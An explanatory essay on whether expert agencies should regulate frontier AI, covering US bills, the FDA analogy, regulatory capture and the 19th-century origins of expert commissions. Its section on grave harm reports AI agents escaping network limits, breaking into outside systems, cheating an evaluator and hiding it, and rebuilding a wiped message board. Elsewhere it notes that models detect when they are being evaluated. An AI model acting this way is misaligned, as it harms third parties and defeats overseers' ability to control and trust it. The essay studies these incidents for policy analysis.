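# Expert agencies for frontier AI and the limits that individual rights place on them

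## What expert agencies are and what they would do about frontier AI

An expert agency is a public body, staffed by specialists, that a legislature has given power to make rules, investigate or decide cases in one field. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Some American lawmakers, AI companies and campaign groups now want a body of this general kind for frontier AI, though they disagree about how much power it should have to issue orders.

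A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes from year to year, so a law needs a measurable threshold, and drafters usually choose the computing power used in training. The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), uses money instead. For a system to be covered, the computing for its training must cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

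Such definitions can leave out the cases they are meant to cover. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as worded might well not cover the event that prompted it.

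Somebody therefore has to draw these lines and redraw them later. A legislature can delegate this work, which means granting part of its decision-making power to another body, but proposals differ greatly in how much they would delegate. ControlAI would have Congress delegate most of the technical judgement. A board of experts would define the thresholds, and the regulator could forbid an AI system to access outside networks, even with authorisation, if it deemed the scope of that access unsafe. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, would delegate far less. Under her plan, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress itself would decide whether any AI company worth $1 billion or more could operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would handle only smaller firms.

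### Three powers and four kinds of body

Delegated power takes three forms. An agency makes rules when it sets requirements for a whole class of people or firms. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have a Commerce Department official write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). An agency investigates and enforces when it finds out what happened and penalises breaches. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations. An agency decides cases when it applies a rule to one named party, as ControlAI's proposed regulator would do each time it granted or refused a developer a licence to train a large model.

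Congress can give an agency the power to write rules, look for breaches or judge the accused without giving it all three. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would establish the causes of major cyber incidents and suggest remedies. The board could neither write rules nor enforce them, and its conclusions would not make anybody liable under civil or criminal law. When one agency holds all three powers, much depends on who appoints its heads, who can dismiss them, and what they can compel others to do.

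An advisory testing institute can compel very little. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* summarises a June 2026 House draft that would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and a mandate to produce voluntary guidelines. Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar role. Ministers or officials choose the heads of such bodies and can replace them. This matters less than it would at an agency with binding powers, because a developer can ignore the institute without breaking the law.

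Elected politicians have the most direct control over a department under a minister or president. The US President, for example, appoints the Secretary of Homeland Security with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the Secretary at will, so even if specialists do the department's analysis, their chief answers to the President. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

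An independent commission is meant to protect an agency's heads from dismissal or direction by elected politicians. ControlAI's model is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets. The President would nominate and the Senate confirm several commissioners with staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Staggered terms ordinarily keep a president from filling every seat at once, but they do not prevent a president from firing commissioners, and ControlAI's text contains no rule on dismissal. ControlAI also concedes that Congress might prefer to leave the regulator inside a department, so the group evidently cares more about the licensing power than about who holds it.

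The last kind is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. Its owners or trustees choose its head, and the government controls it through the threat of revoking its licence. It has no state power of its own; a developer gives it access because a statute requires the developer to get an assessment from someone. The FRONTIER Act relies on such verifiers.

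Experts disagree about whether private verifiers would do this work well. OpenAI (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, favors many sources of expertise over a single gatekeeper, and wants CAISI to certify private assessors and help fund new ones. The advocacy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, replies in effect that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do the checking first and keep the authority to act even after private firms take over. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with roughly five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be both faster and more independent than an industry of assessors that would first have to be built.

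### Expert advice and expert decision

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings with its response and make the final decision. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

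OpenAI would be subject to this regime and, unsurprisingly, prefers to leave the final decision to developers. It argues that a new institution should become competent and credible before it gets much authority. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate models, because an understaffed evaluator will miss its deadlines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, would go further and let the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

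Advice can also become binding while still being called advice. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30 more, and would then issue "recommendations". Developers would generally have to carry these out before deploying the model. That makes them orders in practice, at least until the deadline passes, when this bill too would let the company go ahead.

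An expert agency works in one field and exists because elected legislators created it and have not abolished it. Expert government in this sense is narrower than technocracy, in which technical specialists such as engineers or economists run the state in place of politicians. It also differs from epistocracy, which distributes political power by knowledge, because it leaves every citizen's vote equal. John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes was epistocratic. Critics have long suspected that enough expert agencies, each hard for voters to influence, would amount to technocracy anyway.

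### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to build a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly states that this does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. In September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal and external safety audits.

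Several US states have set their own rules. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Britain has a testing institute, but it lacks a regulator's powers.

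After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An AI bill would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto, as Rob Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats must therefore find four Republican senators to bring a bill to a vote and eleven to override a veto by Trump, who has so far resisted binding rules. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas should go into a final bill (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

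On 19 November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same short title for a different plan.) The announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The same day, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote.

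The revision mainly concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Jacobs takes the same position, and Lieu, who is drafting a testing and auditing bill, says he would reject any federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules. OpenAI wants a single national framework that displaces state laws on the same risks. Preemption affects how many expert bodies a developer must satisfy, and whether a state can keep a stricter one if the federal agency is reluctant to act.

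### Who would decide

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. MeriTalk reports that under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test those systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers meet the federal safeguards.

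The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Congress would make the largest decision itself. But the bill defines superintelligence partly by abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down, so experts would still have to test whether a particular model has them.

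ControlAI also wants to prohibit superintelligence, but it would have the regulator enforce the ban. It would require separate licences for developers training a model above the threshold, for large data centres to operate, and for firms building applications on a licensed model.

| Proposal | Main expert body | Who decides whether a model may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI, which evaluates and recommends | The developer |
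| Cantwell framework | NIST, with government testers and independent auditors | Auditors check compliance before release; MeriTalk mentions no official with power to refuse |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A federal agency yet to be created | Congress, through the ban and the pause |
| ControlAI proposal | An independent commission with an expert board | The commission, through licences; the board can order a shutdown |

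The strongest of these powers has few stated limits. ControlAI's board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and the proposal describes no hearing beforehand or appeal afterwards. Jacobs and her colleagues promise "due process", the constitutional requirement that the state follow fair procedures before taking life, liberty or property. Due process is one candidate for a fixed limit, meaning a limit on state power that officials may not cross merely because they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. Anyone proposing an expert AI agency therefore has to explain why experts should make these decisions rather than elected politicians, courts or the companies themselves, and which decisions experts may never make, even when they are right about the danger.

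## The case for an expert AI agency, premise by premise

Supporters of an expert AI agency rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from its usual parts, it has six premises:

1. Some harms from frontier AI would be grave and hard to undo.
2. Developers' own incentives leave too much of this risk in place.
3. Judging the risk takes technical knowledge that legislatures and courts lack.
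4. The technology changes faster than statutes do.
5. A public body can acquire the necessary knowledge and use it well.
6. Those who judge better should decide.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons for the state to act at all. Premises 3 and 4 are reasons for Congress and the courts to delegate much of the work, and premise 5 is the reason to think an agency would do it better. Someone can reject any of these and still want AI regulation, for example through lawsuits or a detailed statute. Premise 6 is about who has the right to decide, which testing a model cannot establish.

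### Grave harm and the incentives to prevent it

The best-documented evidence for premise 1 comes from the developers' own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the account of the incident at OpenAI given by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests got round the restrictions on their network access. They passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic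 then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

None of this was a catastrophe. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. This reflects how little evidence of safety there is, but it doesn't show that a disaster is likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether safety training holds up, offers an informed opinion rather than a measurement when he estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

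The claim that some harms would be hard to undo has firmer support. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Once other people have copies of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can use the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to illustrate what it calls the proliferation problem. The white paper, whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, is an early and detailed case for regulating frontier models.

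Sceptics doubt that the harms would be grave. Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* opposes the licensing agency that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress in 2023. It argues that a malevolent AI would have no motive, because the human will to dominate came from evolution, and that an indifferent AI could wipe out humanity by mistake only if it were both superintelligent and ignorant. Neither description fits the agents at OpenAI, which did their damage while working through a test. The essay argues more convincingly that if a danger is distant, nobody yet knows how it would arise, and regulators who wait will know more. That argument was stronger before 2026, when developers had no incidents like OpenAI's to examine.

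Premise 2 starts from the fact that a developer collects the revenue from a risky model while much of the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the company. Hugging Face, for instance, bore some of the harm from another company's tests. Competition adds to the problem because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, each laboratory can slow its own work but not the others', so a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. They also cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power over the eleven months to August 2026 came to as much as $517 billion. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

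Liability might correct these incentives without an agency. If courts make developers pay for the harm they cause, developers have a reason to prevent it, and insurers have a reason to check how careful developers are before setting premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurers can regulate only as far as liability extends. It also argues that no-fault rules, which don't require victims to prove carelessness, generally help because they leave companies fewer defenses. But liability works least well for the harms in premise 1. A company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance, so liability gives it little more reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over than one that would bankrupt it once.

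Competition between countries is a harder problem for premise 2. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he accepts that democracies will do so only to a limited extent while they feel a need to stay ahead of China. An American agency could stop American laboratories from racing one another, but it could not slow a laboratory abroad. Law & Liberty argues that licensing would even help geopolitical rivals by discouraging American companies. Premise 2 thus supports an agency with power over domestic developers, but such an agency would remove only part of the risk.

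### What Congress and the courts can know

Judging this risk takes specialists because nobody can determine a model's dangers from its technical description. Someone who knows what to test for has to test the model repeatedly. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model's average error usually falls smoothly as developers train it with more computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Their examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Models can also gain abilities after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things it cannot do alone. Other users keep finding ways around the safeguards.

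They proposed that experts and other interested groups develop safety standards, that developers be required to give regulators information about their work, and that an authority enforce the standards. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. In 2023 they judged that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. The break-ins of 2026 put that judgement in doubt, at least for hacking.

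Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks that courts and general law can do most of what an expert agency would do. Tort law already gives people redress for harm, contract law governs agreements, and criminal law covers fraud and break-ins, whatever technology the offender uses. Judges extend these principles one case at a time, once the facts are known. Against premise 3, Dickinson argues, drawing partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek, that agencies also lack the necessary knowledge, because it is local and constantly changing, and no central body could collect it. A regulator has to guess where a technology is going, while a judge only has to decide who pays for something that has already happened, and can hear expert witnesses from both sides.

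Liability law works well when harms are frequent, limited and can be compensated. It works less well when they are sudden and irreversible, because a lawsuit begins after the damage. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that such lawsuits take years, and that many linking chatbots to psychosis and suicide are still pending. It proposes leaving the vast majority of algorithms to the common law and considering whether to require permission before sale for some systems whose failures would be severe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expresses less confidence in both methods. It finds that opaque systems, and long chains of companies that build and adapt them, undermine the assumptions of liability law. It also questions whether rules made in advance can reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use.

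The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also challenges premise 3 in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), by questioning which expertise the agency would have. It accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argues that the risks of AI in transport or policing differ from its risks in music or gaming, and that existing agencies already know those fields. An agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become what R Street calls "a shadow legislator". This is a strong objection to a general AI regulator, but a weaker one to an agency confined to frontier models, because a model can have abilities such as breaking into computer networks before anyone applies it in a particular industry.

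Premise 4 has support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said when he introduced it that Congress must ensure regulation "keeps pace", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a statutory threshold can become outdated. The 2024 bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in ControlAI's proposal. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computing power on each question, so its performance depended less on the amount used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that a smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding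 and mathematics but would almost certainly have escaped the bill. The computing power used in training also became harder to measure, because officials would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs that developers restart, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even a highly competent agency that kept the threshold current would be updating a poor proxy for danger. They would instead have the law cover large developers, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research or computing power. Congress could write that definition into a statute and leave it there for years. It could do the same with a definition of harms. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let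 the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A statute that describes firms or harms goes out of date more slowly than one that describes technology, so premise 4 gives Congress a good reason to delegate the tests and technical standards but a weaker one to delegate the scope of the law.

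Agencies can fall behind as well. Dickinson warns of "ossification", in which rulemaking procedures become so burdensome that an agency cannot or will not update its rules. R Street Institute adds that companies change their systems weekly or even daily, so many assessments would be obsolete before anyone finished them. Law & Liberty argues that a detailed code soon goes out of date, while a vague standard such as "safe" stays current only because it gives officials enormous discretion. Anyone who wants an agency to keep up has to accept much of that discretion and find other ways to restrain it.

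### Whether an agency can learn enough

People usually cite the FDA as evidence that a public body can learn a difficult field. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* argues that the agency built its expertise through the approval process. Before a product could spread, companies had to give the agency valuable information and prove that the product was safe and effective, so officials learned from each application. If this is right, OpenAI's advice that an institution should become competent before it gets much authority is partly wrong about the order, because the FDA gained some of its competence by using its authority.

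In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the model would transfer to frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find that frontier AI fits this model badly in four respects, and other writers' concerns help explain why.

The product that an AI agency would regulate is hard to define. A medicine has a fixed composition, and the FDA's control over it centres on the moment of marketing. The AI Now Institute (2024), which draws lessons from the FDA but rejects it as a road map, asks what the equivalent moment would be for AI. It notes that Walmart would be an AI company if building a system for internal use counts. But an agency that regulated only sales would have had no authority over OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems before any release.

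AI also involves Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can put reliable odds on the harm. A drug trial measures the rate of a side effect in hundreds or thousands of patients, but there is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes. The risks may also spread from one place to another. Unlike a bad drug, which mostly harms those who take it, a stolen model can harm people who never used it. Finally, one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell the product, so the company with the licence may not control what goes wrong.

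Carpenter and Ezell criticise only approval "simplistically applied", and they expect better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation to help with some of these problems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It takes the FDA, the aviation regulator and the nuclear regulator as models and predicts that an AI scheme would be more flexible than its predecessors. Before starting development, developers would have to make a safety case, which is an organised argument, based on evidence, that a model is safe enough. But developers will struggle to show in advance that a model's abilities are harmless if they cannot predict what those abilities will be. Anderljung and colleagues suggest predicting them from experiments on smaller models, but this method is least reliable for the sudden jumps in ability that worry them most.

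Even a finished model may mislead its examiners. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares several kinds of AI oversight and gives the FDA's regulation of medical devices that contain AI his highest rating for accountability. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices, 76% of them in radiology. Most perform narrow tasks that reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI. But recent frontier models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, which a drug in a trial cannot do. Rost argues that full access to the models' weights and training records does not solve this problem. He made the ratings alone and warns that his six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions, but the problem with testing does not depend on his ratings.

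An agency would also need people who could run and interpret such tests. Agency jobs pay less than industry jobs, and Law & Liberty concludes that officials' understanding will always lag behind developments in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. This is a serious objection, but the incident at OpenAI weakens it somewhat. Well-paid engineers with direct access to the system saw warning signs in May and did not understand them for two months. An agency can be useful without knowing more than a laboratory, because it can look for problems that a laboratory in a hurry to finish its next model has less reason to investigate.

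### Whether an agency would decide well

Even if the agency learned enough, it could make bad decisions by letting harmful products through or holding back good ones. The FDA has done both, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

The FDA's most famous success was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly declined to approve it. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, and he blamed the law.

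The FDA has also missed dangers. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. David Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. Only three of the 222 were withdrawn, so in most of these cases the agency corrected its information about the drug and left it on sale.

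Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, compared the two kinds of error by studying laws that Congress passed beginning in 1992, under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to review applications faster. They estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved under these laws and that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. If these estimates are even roughly right, the FDA had previously been too slow. One explanation, from Law & Liberty, is that the public blames officials who approve something harmful but rarely notices a good product they kept off the market.

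These figures are hard to apply to AI. Researchers can count drug errors, and the FDA usually has time to correct them. If premise 1 is true, a single wrong approval of a frontier model could outweigh every gain from faster review. If it is false, the drug figures suggest that delay would probably do more harm than an AI agency prevented. An agency also has to measure benefits to know when it is being too cautious. The FDA weighs a drug's dangers against its benefits to patients, but AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* finds that AI policy has concentrated on risk and done too little to evaluate whether systems work.

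The fees that made the FDA faster also gave drug companies some influence over it. By one 2022 estimate, company fees paid for 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates their use with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now Institute thinks this significantly weakens the agency's power. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, writing, as quoted by Dickinson, that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Each company has a great deal to gain from a favourable rule and will pay people to fight for it, while each member of the public loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile.

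Staffing creates a second route, because people who understand an industry have often worked in it or hope to do so later. Scott Gottlieb promoted cheaper follow-on versions of biological drugs as FDA commissioner, then joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of them, within four months of announcing his resignation. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. But AI Now points out that such restrictions can keep out the best candidates, which worsens the shortage of expertise.

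Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) gives an insider's account of regulatory capture. Its author chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. Congress meant broadcast licences to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but he says the industry gradually got those obligations weakened or removed, and that the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. He expects the same to happen with AI licences and adds that they would miss "pirate" AI, since anyone can download a free model and modify it. R Street Institute agrees about the danger of capture and concludes there should be no new agency. The former chairman still wants one, with expert staff and real enforcement powers, to set standards for everyone who offers AI.

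His distinction between licences and standards seems right as far as capture is concerned. Without an agency, the industry already makes the decisions, so even a fully captured agency would often leave things much as they are. A licence can make matters worse, because it gives established companies a legal ban on competitors, which they could not get by themselves. General standards are also open to industry pressure, since large companies can meet expensive requirements more easily, but standards do not exclude anyone outright. Such pressure has already begun, with Anthropic showing lawmakers a bill that it wrote itself. Under that bill, laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

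### From better judgement to the right to decide

Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that the experts should decide. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation would prolong the patient's life, but still needs the patient's consent to operate. Estlund argues that knowing more about politics does not by itself give people authority over others who could reasonably refuse to accept it, though he does not deny that some people know more or that their knowledge matters.

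An agency can partly answer this by pointing out that elected legislators gave it the job. Premise 6 is more plausible if it is limited to the claim that a legislature may let those who judge better decide how to reach a goal the legislature has chosen. But it is hard to tell the means from the goal. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, say that a developer should not release a model whose severe risks it cannot reduce "with sufficiently high confidence". Testers can measure how confident they are, but they cannot determine by testing how much confidence is sufficient.

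An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Testers want to know whether a new model helps amateurs break into the control systems of water utilities. They arrange 500 practice attacks without the model and 500 with it. The amateurs succeed 10 times (2%) without the model and 30 times (6%) with it. Whether the model raised the success rate is a question of fact. A statistician can calculate that the true increase probably lies between about 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points. Security specialists can debate whether these amateurs resemble real attackers and whether a free model would have helped them just as much. Better knowledge improves the answers to all of these questions.

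Now suppose that real attackers make 50 attempts a year, with or without the new model. If releasing it raises their success rate from 2% to 6%, about three attacks a year would succeed instead of one. The model would also help utilities find their own weaknesses and make a large number of programmers more productive. Deciding whether these benefits justify two more successful attacks a year takes a value judgment. Two specialists could agree on every number and still disagree about the release, because one gives more weight to the towns that would lose their water supply and the other to the people who would benefit. R Street Institute says there is no scientifically correct way to rank privacy, safety, accuracy and other aims when they conflict.

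Congress could make this choice itself by forbidding any release that would cause more than one additional successful attack a year. The best estimate, two, is over that limit, but the test is uncertain, and the true figure could be as low as 0.8, which is within the limit, or as high as 3.2. Someone must therefore decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. If developers have to prove that their models are within the limit, as drug companies have to prove that their products are safe, the agency will wrongly refuse more models and wrongly approve fewer. Choosing between those errors is also a value judgement, though it looks like a detail of statistical method.

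In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes tests for what a legislature may hand to agencies that politicians cannot direct from day to day, such as central banks. In outline, the legislature must be able to state a clear goal, and the public's preferences about that goal must be reasonably settled. Politicians must find it hard to stick to that goal on their own. The agency must have tools that are likely to work, and it must not have to make big choices about values or about which groups win and lose.

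An independent AI commission would do best on the test about politicians, who will always be tempted to relax safety rules during an economic boom or a race with China. Anthropic's bill suggests that Congress could also state a fairly clear goal. The commission's tools are less certain to work as long as models can recognise when they are being tested. The public may not have settled preferences either. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in a November exit poll considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but this does not show how much technical progress they would give up for safety. The final test is the hardest to meet, because refusing to release a general-purpose model takes a useful tool from many people in order to protect others.

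Even if an AI agency would fail Tucker's tests, there is still a case for one in which specialists measure the risk and elected politicians, or officials they can overrule, decide how much of it to accept. Anthropic's bill divides the work differently. Congress would fix the size of the harm in the statute, and independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. But by CNA's account, the bill attaches no probability to the words "foreseeable" and "imminent", so an unelected judge, who need not be an expert, would decide how likely a disaster must be before the government can stop a model.

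## The debate over government by experts since the 1880s

The idea that specialists should measure and politicians should choose is an old one. Its first American advocates went further and claimed that administration could be a science with its own methods, separate from politics. If so, voters lose little by leaving administrators alone, because elected politicians have already made the political decisions. Most later disputes about expert agencies depend on whether that claim is true.

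### Railways and the first federal commission

On 26 August 1871 a locomotive ran into a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. The railway was liable for negligence, but an investigation found that it had broken no law. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the crash to show how badly the old law suited the new industry. Courts could award damages after an accident, but they could not run a system whose track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890. Prices were even harder to control, because a railway's charges inside Illinois could ruin farmers in Iowa, and in 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating traffic that crossed their borders.

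Congress responded in February 1887 by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission. It had five members with fixed terms, drawn from both parties, and the President could dismiss them only for cause. They could compel testimony, inspect a railway's books and require uniform accounts. It was less clear whether they could set prices, and in 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given them that power explicitly enough. Congress granted it explicitly in 1906 and expanded it in 1910. The courts then largely stopped second-guessing the commission's economic judgments and checked whether it had given the parties a hearing and had enough evidence.

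Caputo stresses the technology, but he acknowledges that farmers had campaigned against the railways for decades before Congress acted. A popular movement therefore helped create the first modern federal agency of experts, which makes it harder to argue that experts simply took power from the people.

### A science apart from politics

Woodrow Wilson, then a 30-year-old college teacher, set out a theory for such commissions in *The Study of Administration*, published in June 1887, four months after the railway law. He called the new national commissioners a delicate extension of the government's work. He complained that political writers had argued for centuries about who should make the law and had left its execution to clerks. Meanwhile, he wrote, government had become so complex that it was "getting to be harder to run a constitution than to frame one".

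Wilson's central claim is that "administration lies outside the proper sphere of politics". In his view, politicians set the tasks and officials choose how to carry them out. Collecting a tax and delivering the mail are administration, but passing the general laws that require them is not. Wilson argued that because administrative methods are separate from the ends they serve, Americans could learn them even from the Prussian monarchy. He compared this to copying the way a murderer sharpens a knife without copying the murder.

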